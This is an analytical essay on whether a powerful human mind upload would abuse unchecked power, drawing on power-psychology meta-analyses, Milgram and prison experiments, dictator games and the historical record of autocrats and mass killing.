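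People who enjoy control don't necessarily want to hurt anyone, but they will try harder than others to get it, so they would probably be overrepresented among the first powerful uploads. An upload that valued control for its own sake would have a reason to dominate people even if it had everything else it could want. This weakens the hopeful argument that abundance would remove the motive for domination.

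### What the pooled evidence shows

Any one experiment of this size can mislead, so researchers also combine the results of many in a meta-analysis. The largest so far, *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues, 2025), combined 1,712 results from 813 samples with 269,534 participants. It found that Keltner's theory holds up well. People with more power pay more attention to rewards, feel better and act with less restraint. Power is linked more strongly to approach than to inhibition, and it affects behavior mostly through people's feelings.

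However, unrestrained behavior includes speaking up at a meeting as well as harassing a colleague, so the findings of Sabey and colleagues don't prove that power makes people worse.

Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, asked more directly whether feeling powerful makes people help, give and cooperate less. Across 106 effects, they found no significant change overall, and it did not matter whether participants had recalled having power or had held a powerful role in the experiment. The effect did depend on whether anyone could see what participants did. Power made them behave better by 0.75 standard deviations when others could see and worse by 0.37 when nobody could, although the second estimate is just compatible with no effect.

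The figure for visible behavior is probably too high. Four of the ten effects it is based on, including the three largest, seem to come from two experiments that Zhu and colleagues counted twice. The unpublished and published versions have identical group sizes and proportions of women. Several other effects in their tables have a sign that contradicts the confidence interval beside it. Still, the remaining six visible effects are all positive and most of the hidden ones are negative, so the pattern does not depend on the duplicates.

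If the pattern is real, power makes people pursue a good reputation more boldly and neglect others more readily when their own reputation is safe. A powerful upload could then be generous in public and behave much worse where nobody could look. Since it might control what we could see, its public generosity would be weak evidence that it was benevolent.

Zhang and Wei (2023) pooled 132 samples on unethical behavior and separated power from status, meaning respect and admiration from others. People behaved less ethically the more power they had, but status had the opposite association. A plausible reason is that people have to keep earning respect or they lose it. An upload that could compel obedience would not need anyone's respect to stay in power. Many of the samples may be correlational, however, in which case unethical people may simply be better at getting power. By contrast, *Elevated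 Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reports that power encourages helpful acts more than status does when those acts bring the helper no status in return.

Two further findings suggest that the effects of power depend on what people think it is for. In four studies with 447 participants, Cai, Guinote and Kou found that power made people with individualist values more corrupt and people with collectivist values less corrupt. They found the same contrast between British and Chinese samples. Zhu and colleagues found no such difference between Eastern and Western samples, but they measured helping and giving, which power may affect differently from corruption.

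*权力接近−抑制行为理论* (Wei and Jiao, 2025), a meta-analysis of 245 samples, separated the effects of holding power from those of feeling powerful. People who felt powerful were bolder, but apart from that feeling, holding power made people more inhibited, possibly because real positions come with duties and with people who notice mistakes. An upload with unchecked power might feel powerful without having such duties.

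Some writers also use evidence about wealth and social class. Tobore, for instance, cites findings that drivers of expensive cars are less likely to stop for pedestrians and that upper-class people are more likely to lie and cheat. Researchers dispute how well such findings hold up. Even reliable findings of this kind would be poor evidence about power, because a rich person may have no control over anyone and the researchers did not assign wealth at random.

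### Whether power amplifies character

The three main meta-analyses seem to disagree. They found that people with power act more boldly and less ethically, but are no less helpful on average. One explanation is that power amplifies people's existing tendencies. In *Why power makes people bolder*, a W. P. Carey School of Business article about the 2025 meta-analysis, Sabey compares power to caffeine and says it is linked to both helping others and aggression.

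A simple example shows how this could produce all three results. Suppose half of a group leans toward helping strangers, half leans toward exploiting them, and power pushes everyone half a standard deviation further in the direction they already lean. A researcher who measures boldness will find more of it, one who measures average helpfulness will find no change because the two halves cancel out, and one who counts only unethical acts will find more of them.

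Some direct evidence supports this view. Giurge and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2001), who found that power made people who were already concerned about others more concerned. Bendahan and colleagues cite DeCelles and colleagues (2012), who found that power led to self-interested behavior mainly in people who did not see being moral as an important part of who they were.

But Bendahan and colleagues' own results fit the theory badly. If power amplified character, it should have made selfish leaders worse much faster than unselfish ones, and honest leaders should have resisted it. The researchers tested for both patterns and found neither. The design of their game may partly explain this, because it offered large rewards for taking and only small opportunities for giving, so even a leader who had become more generous could do little to show it.

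Amplification also cannot easily explain why visibility matters so much. If power strengthened a fixed tendency to be kind or unkind, it should not make people more generous in public and less generous in private. Power could have this effect if it strengthened a desire to look good.

The theory is also hard to disprove, because if someone who seemed kind becomes cruel in office, a defender can always say the cruelty was there all along. Researchers can test the theory properly only by measuring people's traits before giving them power, as Bendahan and colleagues did.

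Even if the theory is right, choosing a kind person to upload would not be enough, because power would also amplify that person's faults. Most kind people hold grudges, favor their friends and are sometimes too sure of themselves.

### From minutes to centuries

These experiments resemble an upload's situation in that the leaders had unchecked power within the game. Followers could not refuse, retaliate or find out which leader had taken their money. But each leader controlled only a small part of a few people's lives, and outside the game friends, teachers and police could still hold the leaders to account.

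The small stakes could mislead us in either direction. Most people who would take $10 from an anonymous classmate in a game would never kill or enslave anyone. But in both payoff experiments, people behaved worse when they could gain more, and no laboratory can offer a prize like lasting control over the world.

We can learn even less from the experiments about the effects of holding power for a long time. Bendahan and colleagues describe a gradual slide in their leaders' behavior, but it followed increases in power, and leaders whose power stayed the same behaved no worse at the end than at the beginning. No group had a great deal of power from the start and kept it. The results are therefore no evidence that people get worse just by holding power for longer, and 15 decisions are too few to show that they don't.

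We also can't extend the trend over the centuries that an upload might live through. The percentage of leaders who made an antisocial choice every time rose by 19 points over two stages. At that rate, it would reach 100 percent after about seven more stages, before the end of the day, which is implausible.

The experiments are more useful for judging what people say before they have power. Of the 67 leaders who had rejected the antisocial option in the poll and then gained power, 54 chose to take from their followers at least once in the next ten decisions. They had only said what a responsible leader should do, without promising to do it, and most of them probably meant what they said. If we ask candidates for uploading how a good ruler would behave, they will probably be just as sincere, but we should not rely on their answers.

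## Obedience, prison and anonymity experiments

The leaders in the payoff experiments made their own decisions and profited from the harm they did. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram studied people who gained nothing by hurting a stranger but were told to do it by an authority. His results are mainly evidence about how a ruler's subordinates would behave. An upload's subordinates would be its own copies and any people it employed. Experiments on anonymity are better evidence about the ruler, because they lower participants' risk of being caught, as the ring of Gyges does for its wearer.

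### Milgram's obedience experiments

In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Milgram describes an experiment with 40 men from around New Haven who thought they had volunteered for a study of memory. Each man met a likable accountant who worked for Milgram but posed as another volunteer. A rigged draw made the accountant the "learner" and the real volunteer the "teacher". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room, and the teacher tested him on pairs of words. For each mistake, the teacher was told to give him an electric shock 15 volts stronger than the last, up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, but each teacher had felt a real one of 45 volts from the same machine.

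At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, and after that the teacher heard nothing. When a teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter asked him to continue, then said that the experiment required it, then that it was essential, and finally that he had no choice. If he still refused, the session ended.

None of the 40 men stopped before 300 volts. Fourteen stopped between 300 and 375, and the other 26, or 65 percent, went to 450. Yale psychology students who had read a description of the experiment predicted, on average, that about 1 percent would go that far. Many of the men sweated, trembled or stuttered, and 14 had fits of nervous laughter.

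Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment in all. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled the 21 in which obeying meant going to 450 volts, and found that 323 of 740 people, or 44 percent, did so. The rate varied enormously from one version to another:

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, shouting protests | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
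| Teacher holds the learner's hand on a shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative of the teacher | 3 of 20 |
| Experimenter leaves and tells the teacher to carry on | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree about going on | 4 of 20 |
| Two other teachers refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
| Someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 |
| Teacher chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 |

Milgram devised these versions as he went along and tested only 20 or 40 people in each. Haslam and colleagues note that the experimenter often pressed teachers harder than the published script allowed. Still, several of the differences between versions are far too large to be due to chance.

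The version in which teachers chose the shock level comes closest to testing a person in command. *The Perils of Obedience* reports that these teachers used less than 60 volts on average, below the point where the learner first grunted. Of the 40 teachers, 28 never went above 75 volts and 38 never went above 150, where the learner first protested loudly. The other two went to 325 and 450 volts. Milgram concluded that the obedient teachers in his other experiments were not sadists waiting for permission. The result is encouraging because it suggests that few people hurt others just because they can. But the teachers had nothing to gain by hurting the learner, whereas a ruler might, and they knew that a scientist was studying them.

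The results for subordinates are more worrying. When the teacher only read out the words and someone else pressed the switch, nearly everyone continued to the end. Much of the work in any tyranny is similarly indirect, such as keeping records and arranging transport. An upload could split a cruel task among thousands of copies so that hardly any of them did the cruel part.

Copying also removes the protection that ordinary societies get from differences between people. Suppose a ruler needs 20 officials to carry out an atrocity, and each has a 65 percent chance of obeying. If the officials are different people who decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.65 to the power of 20, or about 1 in 5,500. If they are fresh copies of one person in the same situation, they will all decide the same way, so the chance is 65 percent. For copies that had lived apart for a while, the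 chance would be in between. Real officials also influence one another, and a few who refuse can lead others to refuse, as the two defiant teachers did, but a population of near-identical copies may have nobody to refuse first.

### Do people still obey?

For ethical reasons, researchers can no longer put volunteers through Milgram's whole procedure. In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), the psychologist Jerry Burger therefore stopped at 150 volts, the point where the learner first demands to leave. He chose that point because about four in five of the people who passed it in Milgram's experiments had gone on to 450 volts. Of Burger's 40 participants, 70 percent were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5 percent in the most similar of Milgram's versions, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

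*Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues, 2017) used Burger's method in Poland and concluded that people were about as obedient as in Milgram's day. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology, which announced the result, said that 90 percent of the 80 participants pressed all ten switches. This figure is not comparable with Milgram's 65 percent, because the procedure ended at a third of his maximum voltage.

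*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports another Polish experiment, in which half of the 80 participants spent about eight minutes teaching the learner before they tested him. The researchers expected this to create a bond. Of the 40 who had taught him, 31 went to 150 volts, compared with 36 of the 40 who had not. That difference could easily be chance, although those who had taught him needed more frequent urging to continue. For the participants' sake, the researchers had cut the learner's final demand to leave, so those who obeyed never heard him ask to stop.

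Milgram's volunteers overwhelmingly said afterwards that they had believed in the shocks, which counts against the long-standing objection that they saw through the trick. Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris reanalyzed Milgram's data and describe the results in Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. They found that those who obeyed believed about as strongly as those who refused. The volunteers may have claimed to believe partly to please the experimenter, but disbelief alone is unlikely to explain why so many of them were visibly distressed.

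### Why people obeyed

Milgram thought that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and no longer feel fully responsible. In *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* (2012), Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead for "engaged followership", in which people do harm because they identify with a leader and believe that the leader's cause is good. They point out that participants often continued when the experimenter said that the experiment required it, but usually refused when he said they had no choice. Blind obedience should have produced the opposite result. After Milgram had explained the experiment, some participants told him they were happy to have helped science.

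Grzyb and Dolinski defend Milgram. They think the order failed because it contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave whenever they liked. They also cite a study in which people obeyed just as often when they believed they were helping with a commercial marketing test, which is not a noble cause. In *Engaged followership and toxic science* (2022), Birney, Reicher and colleagues tested their own theory with an online task presented as either neuroscience or social science. They expected people to persist longer for neuroscience because it seems more scientific. People did so in the first two studies but not in the third.

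Interviews with Milgram's participants don't clearly support either theory. Haslam and Reicher acknowledge in *A truth that does not always speak its name* that many participants said they had trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm, and that relatively few said they had acted out of commitment to him. Participants may also have given whichever explanation made them look best.

*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes how David Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked 136 recordings to see whether teachers had followed the five steps required for each shock, such as announcing the voltage and reading out the correct answer. None of the fully obedient teachers followed the steps throughout. These teachers broke the rules in 48 percent of their shock sequences, most often by reading the next question while the learner was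 screaming and couldn't hear it. Teachers who eventually quit broke the rules in 31 percent.

These findings count against the view that the teachers were devoted to the research, since they were ruining the memory test while still giving the shocks. But the gap between the two groups may be partly due to timing, because teachers broke more rules as the protests grew louder, and those who quit missed the later part of the session. We also cannot tell from the tapes whether people rushed the procedure because they no longer cared about it or because they were desperate for it to end.

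If people obey because they hand over responsibility, an upload's copies would probably obey it about as readily as anyone else would. If people obey because they share a leader's aims, the copies would be unusually willing followers, since they would start with the same aims. Copies of a decent person would also share that person's reasons to refuse, but they might trust the original's judgment more than an outsider would, since they would regard it as their own.

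### Two mock prisons

In August 1971 Philip Zimbardo built a mock prison in the basement of Stanford University's psychology department and randomly assigned male students to be guards or prisoners. He had planned to run the experiment for two weeks. Some guards humiliated and harassed the prisoners so badly that several broke down, and Zimbardo ended the experiment after six days. He concluded that the guards' brutality was a natural result of wearing the uniform and having the power that came with it.

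The guards had more guidance than this suggests. Haslam and Reicher quote the briefing in which Zimbardo told the guards they could make prisoners feel bored, afraid and completely under the prison's control. In *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), Thibault Le Texier used the project's archives and recordings to show that the guidance went much further. Many of the prison's rules came from an earlier mock prison run by one of Zimbardo's students, who then served as warden and urged a reluctant guard to be tougher. Le Texier also found that the guards did not realize they were subjects and thought their job was to help the researchers study the prisoners.

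Much of the cruelty may therefore have been a kind of obedience. We can still learn from the experiment what happens when someone in charge hints at cruelty and leaves the details to others. Not every guard was brutal, but the brutal ones acted on their own initiative. A powerful upload might never have to order abuse if its subordinates could guess what it wanted.

Zimbardo's volunteers may also have been unusual. In a 2007 study, the psychologists Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed two versions of a newspaper advertisement. One sought volunteers for "a psychological study of prison life", as Zimbardo's had, and the other did not mention prison. People who answered the prison advertisement scored higher on aggressiveness, narcissism and the desire for dominance, and lower on empathy. Zimbardo's random assignment made the guards and prisoners alike at the start, but it could not make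 either group typical of people in general. A call for volunteers to be uploaded could have the same selection effect.

Haslam and Reicher ran a different mock prison with the BBC in 2001 and did not direct the guards. The guards did not become tyrants, and they never formed a united group. The prisoners did unite, successfully challenged the guards, and set up a more equal system with them. When that system began to fail, a committed group of participants planned a new and much harsher regime. The researchers ended the study before that regime took over.

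Haslam and Reicher take this as evidence that tyranny depends more on shared belief than on roles. The evidence is thin, because each study followed one group in one prison and had no comparison group. The men in the BBC prison also knew that millions of people would watch them on television, which made them accountable. Even so, the result counts against Zimbardo's claim that the role of guard is enough to make people cruel. It is less reassuring about power in general, because the people who planned the harsher regime wanted power and had not just been given it by lot.

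### What people do when they are anonymous

Zimbardo studied anonymity before he studied prisons. In an experiment he published in 1969, he asked women at New York University to give electric shocks, again fake, to another woman. Some wore hoods and loose coats and never heard one another's names, while others wore large name tags. The hooded women held the shock button down about twice as long. Zimbardo's explanation was deindividuation, in which people who stop feeling identifiable lose their usual restraint. But when he repeated the experiment with Belgian soldiers, the hooded men gave shorter shocks than the others.

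Robert Johnson and Leslie Downing suggested in 1979 that the sinister look of Zimbardo's costume may have affected his results. They dressed some women in robes like those of the Ku Klux Klan and others in nurses' uniforms. Anonymity made the women in nurses' uniforms give weaker shocks. *Deindividuation and Antinormative Behavior* (1998), a meta-analysis of 60 studies by Tom Postmes and Russell Spears, found little support for the idea that anonymity makes people break society's rules. It found that anonymous people followed the norms of their immediate situation more closely, whether kind or cruel.

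This is evidence against Glaucon's claim that only the fear of discovery keeps people just, but it does not show that an anonymous ruler would be safe. An upload with unchecked power would largely create its own situation, and if most of those around it were copies of itself, the local norms would be its own opinions.

In a classroom exercise published in 1985, David Dodd asked 229 students a question very close to Glaucon's. They wrote down, anonymously, what they would do if they could do anything humanly possible and be certain of escaping detection and blame. Some were taking his classes in a maximum-security prison. Dodd classed 36 percent of the answers as antisocial, 19 percent as unconventional but not clearly harmful, 36 percent as neutral, and 9 percent as helpful to others. The most common answer was to rob a bank. The prisoners' answers were about as antisocial as the other students'.

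These answers are poor evidence of what people would do, because the question invites fantasy and a student who writes "rob a bank" in a few seconds may be joking. But the low proportion of helpful answers is striking, because the students could have imagined stealing from a tyrant or secretly paying a stranger's debts. Few people seem to think first of the good they could do when they imagine escaping accountability.

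### Giving, taking and destroying

Lönnqvist and Walkowitz (2019), in *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity*, ran a dictator game in which 474 students in private cubicles each got €10 to divide with an anonymous stranger. The students could split the money equally or keep €8, and 34 percent split it equally. Half had first written about how the other person would feel, which made them report more empathy. Of these, 37 percent chose the equal split, compared with 31 percent of students who had written about the weather, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but it suggests that feeling more sympathy for someone doesn't always make people treat that person better, even when doing so costs only €3.

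In most dictator games the experimenter can find out who gave what. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues (1994) used a double-blind procedure, in which not even the experimenters could connect a decision with the person who made it. Nearly two-thirds of the dictators kept everything, compared with about a fifth in a well-known earlier experiment. This doesn't establish that generosity depends heavily on an audience, because Hoffman and colleagues had changed other things as well. When Franziska Barmettler, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder (2012) changed only whether the experimenter could see the decisions, they found no significant difference, so some people evidently give even when nobody can know about it.

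People who give money away in dictator games may not do so out of concern for the other person. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), the economist John List gave two players $5 each and gave one of them, the dictator, another $5 to keep or share. When dictators could only give, 71 percent gave something. When they could also take $1 from the other player, only 35 percent gave. When they could take all $5, only 10 percent gave, and about 40 percent took everything. If dictators gave because they cared how much the other person had, the option to take money should not have stopped so many of them from giving. A likely explanation is that people want to avoid being as mean as they could be, and giving nothing no longer looks like the meanest choice when they could take money instead.

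An upload that could take everything might therefore feel generous for taking only half. But List found that when both players had earned their money by working, most dictators neither gave nor took. People seem to respect what others have earned even when they could take it, so how an upload treated biological people might depend partly on whether it thought they had earned what they owned.

Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh (2009) gave pairs of players money and let each destroy some of the other's, which, unlike taking it, gained them nothing. In one version the computer also destroyed money at random, so victims could not tell whether a person was responsible. Players in that version destroyed money in almost 40 percent of their decisions. Some may have been bored, or may have expected the other player to do the same. Still, the result shows that the restraint Milgram found when people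 could choose how strong a shock to give doesn't extend to every kind of harm.

### Lost wallets

The most hopeful evidence comes from outside the laboratory. For *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Alain Cohn and colleagues had assistants hand in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels, museums and other public places in 40 countries. Each assistant told an employee they had found the wallet outside and had to go. The transparent wallets contained business cards with the owner's email address. Employees contacted the owner of 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with about $13. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried about $94, and the figure rose to 72 percent.

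People surveyed beforehand had expected the opposite. Cohn and colleagues give two explanations. Employees cared somewhat about the owner, since they were more likely to report a wallet that contained a key, which was useful only to the owner. They also did not want to think of themselves as thieves, and keeping $94 feels more like theft than keeping an empty wallet does.

This seems to conflict with the payoff experiments, in which leaders took more when they could gain more. The difference may be in how people describe the act to themselves. Keeping the wallet would have been stealing from a named person, while the leaders were choosing among options an experimenter had given them. If so, a powerful upload would be most dangerous when it could call theft or murder something else, such as policy. The wallet study is also a weaker test of secrecy than the ring. An employee who kept the money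 could not rule out that the person who had handed in the wallet would come back to ask about it, and $94 is not enough to change anyone's life.

### The importance of the minority

If copies of a single person might rule, the spread of behavior matters more than the average. In the experiment where teachers chose the shock level, 2 of 40 (5 percent) went beyond the learner's first loud protest. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly range from under 1 percent to about 17 percent.

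Suppose 5 percent of people would be willing to cause this kind of harm. A council of 101 people chosen at random would have about five such members, and the chance that they would form a majority is practically zero. If we instead fill all 101 seats with copies of one randomly chosen person, there is a 5 percent chance that every member would be willing and a 95 percent chance that none would. The expected number of harmful members is the same in both cases, but only the council of copies carries a serious risk of disaster.

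This calculation assumes that the harmful 5 percent are a fixed type of person. Most of these experiments observed each participant only once or for a few minutes, so they don't show whether a minority would always do harm or nearly everyone would do it occasionally. If only a fixed minority would do harm, a good enough test could keep them from becoming uploads. But if each of us has a 5 percent chance of doing serious harm whenever we are free to do it, then someone who faces 100 such occasions has a 99.4 percent chance of doing it at least once. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed could face 100 such occasions in less than an hour.

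## How rulers without checks have behaved

Experimenters cannot give someone a country to rule for decades, but history includes rulers who answered to almost nobody. In the online essay *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley argues from their record that we could not trust uploads with superhuman abilities. Dearnaley writes that hardly any autocrats have served their citizens' well-being, but acknowledges that autocrats are "possibly a biased sample".

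A lot depends on that remark, because the crimes of autocrats could reflect a selection effect, a corruption effect or both.

### Regime type and mass killing

The political scientist Rudolph Rummel counted the people whom governments had killed outside battle, including in massacres, labor camps and deliberate famines. His *20th Century Democide* puts the total from 1900 to 1987 at almost 170 million, more than four times the number who died fighting. A handful of regimes with nearly absolute power, chiefly the Soviet Union, Communist China and Nazi Germany, killed about 128 million of them. Democracies killed far fewer people, nearly all of them foreigners in wartime, and Rummel says that officials hid these killings from the public. He concluded that governments kill more people the more power they have.

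Totals like these cannot show what else the murderous regimes had in common. Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, therefore compared countries that were already in serious trouble. She took 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. In 35 of them, the government or its rivals went on to try to destroy an ethnic or political group. Six conditions in the year before helped to tell these 35 from the rest:

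| Condition | Multiplies the odds of mass killing by |
|---|---|
| Autocratic government | 3.5 |
| An earlier mass killing since 1955 | 3.4 |
| Little foreign trade | 2.6 |
| Leaders drawn from an ethnic minority | 2.6 |
| Leaders with an exclusionary ideology | 2.6 |
| Severe upheaval in the past 15 years | 1.7 |

A country in crisis with none of the six conditions had a 2.8 percent chance of mass killing. That is odds of 0.029, the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Autocracy multiplies the odds by 3.5, to about 0.10, or a 9 percent chance. If the autocracy also trades little, the odds rise by a further factor of 2.6, and if it has been through severe upheaval, by another 1.7. Together, these three conditions bring the odds to about 0.45, or a chance of roughly 30 percent. With all six conditions, including an exclusionary ideology (a belief system that justifies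 persecuting or eliminating whole categories of people), the chance is 90 percent.

These figures are rough. *New Lessons Learned?* (Hazlett 2011) found that Harff's model gives no usable forecast unless adjusted. But the figures fit a more modest claim than Rummel's. In a later assessment of Rummel's work, Harff calls a regime's power "a permissive condition, not a root cause" of mass violence. Saudi Arabia is among the most authoritarian states, yet its executions number in the hundreds. Democratic Sri Lanka sent out squads in 1989 and 1990 that killed between 13,000 and 30,000 rebels and suspected supporters. Harff also thinks Rummel usually chose death tolls near the top of the range. Rummel's ranking of regimes does not depend on this, because even his highest estimate for democracies is below his lowest for authoritarian governments.

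Krain (1997), in *State-Sponsored Mass Murder*, goes further than Harff, arguing that civil war and similar political openings predict mass killing better than the concentration of power does. They may disagree partly because democracy is treated as a single thing. *From Repression to Genocide*, a paper from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, cites an earlier analysis that separated formal limits on a leader from mass participation in politics. The limits made mass killing less likely, but participation alone made it more likely. Even a billion enthusiastic supporters would therefore not make an upload safe unless some of them could stop it.

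### What checks do to a ruler's influence

A ruler's character can affect a country only as far as other people let it. Economists have studied this effect using economic growth, which is easier to measure than cruelty. But *National Leadership and Economic Growth* points out that coups are less likely when the economy is doing well, so a slump may lead to a new leader instead of being caused by one. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by looking at leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths is unrelated to the economy. Growth changed after these deaths, most of all in autocracies where the leader had faced few constraints.

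Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025), in *History's Masters*, found the same pattern among European monarchs from the tenth to the eighteenth century. They used ability grades from Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist who rated royals from reference works in the early twentieth century. Such grades are suspect, since a historian may call a king stupid because he lost his wars. To avoid this problem, Ottinger and Voigtländer used inbreeding. Royal families married their relatives for centuries, and the children of close relatives tended to be less able. Nobody chose these kings for their ability, and how closely their parents were related was settled before they had done anything. A child of first cousins has a 1 in 16 chance of inheriting two copies of the same ancestral gene at any given place in the genome. For Charles II, the last Habsburg king of Spain, the chance was about 1 in 4,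 as high as for a child of a brother and sister.

States did better under abler monarchs where the monarch's power was largely unconstrained, but the monarch's ability made no difference where a parliament checked that power. This is evidence about competence, not kindness, though a parliament that can protect a country from a king's stupidity can probably also protect it from some of his cruelty. If an upload had unchecked power, nothing would limit how much its good and bad qualities affected everyone else.

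People other than voters can check a ruler. Jessica Weeks's *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) compares how often different kinds of dictatorship started military disputes. Civilian dictators who answered to a ruling party were about as peaceful as democracies. Personalist dictators, who control the party and the security forces themselves, started more disputes, and so did military regimes. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) reports that whenever the economies of autocracies grow more slowly than those of democracies, the shortfall is concentrated in the personalist regimes.

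But personalist dictators may differ in character from party chairmen, since many of the dictators took power by force. The two groups' records could differ because dictators have no colleagues who can overrule them, because dictators are more inclined to conflict, or both.

### Inheriting power and seizing it

Hereditary monarchs are the nearest thing to a natural experiment on whether power corrupts people or the trouble lies only in the kind of people who seek it. An heir gets a throne by being born first, much as the leaders in the payoff experiments got their power by lot. Heirs with absolute power should behave about as badly as usurpers if power corrupts, and about as well as other people of their time and class if it doesn't.

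The evidence on people who seized power is better. *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (Kim 2016) studied leaders in 162 countries from 1955 to 2004 and sorted them by how they came to office. Revolutionary leaders overthrew the old institutions and remade society. Others who took power irregularly, such as in a coup, mostly changed only who was in charge.

| How the leader came to power | Share of all years | Mass killings begun per 100 years in office |
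|---|---|---|
| By the country's normal rules | 70% | 0.3 |
| By a coup or other irregular means | 17% | 0.8 |
| By revolution | 13% | 2 |

Revolutionary leaders began 18 of the 41 mass killings. After allowing for war, poverty and instability, Kim found that they were still about four times as likely as other leaders to begin one in any given year (1.3 percent versus 0.3 percent). If those rates stayed constant, the chance of beginning one within twenty years would be about 23 percent for revolutionary leaders and 6 percent for other leaders.

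This looks like an unusual selection effect. People who stage coups want power badly enough to risk their lives, yet Kim found no significant difference between them and leaders who took office normally. Among revolutionaries, only those with an exclusionary ideology were significantly more dangerous. Kim argues that revolutions bring forward people who are committed to a vision, tolerate risk and have seen violence work. An unselfish person can have all these traits. If Kim is right, an upload that wanted to perfect the world might be more dangerous than one that wanted to enjoy it.

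Another explanation, which Kim's data cannot rule out, is that revolutionaries often command a disciplined army and party formed during the struggle, whose members are less likely to refuse an order to kill. An upload with loyal copies would have such an organization without having fought a revolution.

Kim's results also bear on whether power corrupts. If holding power for a long time made most people worse, leaders should become more likely to begin a mass killing the longer they stay in office. Among revolutionary leaders, the risk was high at first, fell, and rose sharply again after about six years. Among other leaders, Kim found no significant change with time in office. But these other leaders began only 23 mass killings, too few to reveal a slow increase in risk, and a ruler could become much worse without doing anything as extreme as mass killing.

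There is no equally systematic evidence on heirs. Woods graded royals for virtue as well as intellect, but he had to rely on writers who had their own reasons to praise or blame a king. Heirs also aren't a fair sample of humanity, because courtiers flatter them from infancy and many still have to fight for their thrones. Acharya and Lee describe in *Path Dependence in European Development* how a shortage of close male heirs led to disputes between more distant relatives, which often became wars.

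Individual heirs can at least show whether people abuse power they did not seek. Leopold II inherited the Belgian throne in 1865 and reigned with a parliament that passed labor laws and gave all adult men the vote. From 1885 to 1908 he also owned the Congo Free State, where no parliament limited him. His agents took hostages to force villagers to collect rubber, and soldiers cut off people's hands. Nobody had taken a census beforehand, and estimates of the deaths range from about one million to ten million.

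Leopold ruled Belgium and the Congo in the same years, and the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has used this to argue that a ruler's behavior depends on how many people's support he needs. Racism is an obvious rival explanation for why Leopold treated the two countries differently. Bueno de Mesquita replies that Mobutu Sese Seko, who was himself Congolese, later plundered the same country with the backing of a similarly small group. That answers the objection only in part, because Mobutu did not kill on Leopold's scale. Either way, Leopold's character did not have to change for him to act worse in the Congo, where he faced none of the institutions that restrained him in Belgium.

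### Four rulers

Ivan IV of Russia became grand prince in 1533, when he was three. As a young man he issued a new law code and reformed the army and local government. In 1560 his wife died, and he suspected poison. Four years later one of his commanders, Andrei Kurbsky, defected to Lithuania. In 1565 Ivan set up a private territory with its own force that answered only to him, and in 1570 that force killed thousands of people in the city of Novgorod. He seems to have become a worse ruler over time, but grief, illness and real betrayals could explain the change just as well as power could. Perhaps he was cruel all along. Kurbsky wrote that Ivan had enjoyed throwing animals from high places as a boy, though Kurbsky was an exile who wanted to discredit him.

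Pol Pot's rule was brutal from the start. His movement, the Khmer Rouge, captured Phnom Penh in April 1975 and began driving out its inhabitants the same day. Harff notes that the movement had identified its victims in advance, as part of its ideology. She first estimated that at least 1.9 million people died under its rule, out of a population of about 7 million, but lowered the figure to about 1.2 or 1.3 million after she came across a demographic study by the CIA. Former pupils told the historian David Chandler that Pol Pot had been a gentle and courteous teacher, and they may well have been right about how he treated them.

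The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, who reigned from AD 161 to 180, is the usual example of a ruler not spoiled by supreme power. His predecessor adopted him as heir when he was 16. When he took the throne, he chose to share it with his adoptive brother. After the general Avidius Cassius rebelled in 175, Marcus asked the Senate not to execute any of its members over the revolt. We know this mainly from Cassius Dio, a senator himself, who admired emperors who spared senators. Dio also says that Marcus wanted to exterminate the Iazyges, a people beyond the Danube. Marcus may have been sincerely merciful to people he considered his own but felt little for outsiders, and an upload's benevolence could fail in the same way.

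Ashoka, who ruled most of India in the third century BC, seems to have improved. In an inscription he says his conquest of Kalinga killed 100,000 people, that he now regrets it, and that he hopes to conquer by righteousness instead. Later Buddhist writers claimed he had murdered 99 of his brothers before his conversion to Buddhism, but they had a reason to exaggerate his early cruelty, since it made the conversion more impressive. The inscription is Ashoka's own publicity, and in it he also warns the forest peoples that he still has the power to punish them despite his remorse.

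Nearly everything we know about such rulers comes from people who survived them and often served their successors. A new dynasty had reason to call the last king a monster, and a ruler who killed all his critics and died a natural death could have left behind only praise. We therefore cannot use these four cases to estimate how common each kind of ruler is. They are still evidence against the simple rules that power always corrupts or that it only reveals a ruler's existing character.

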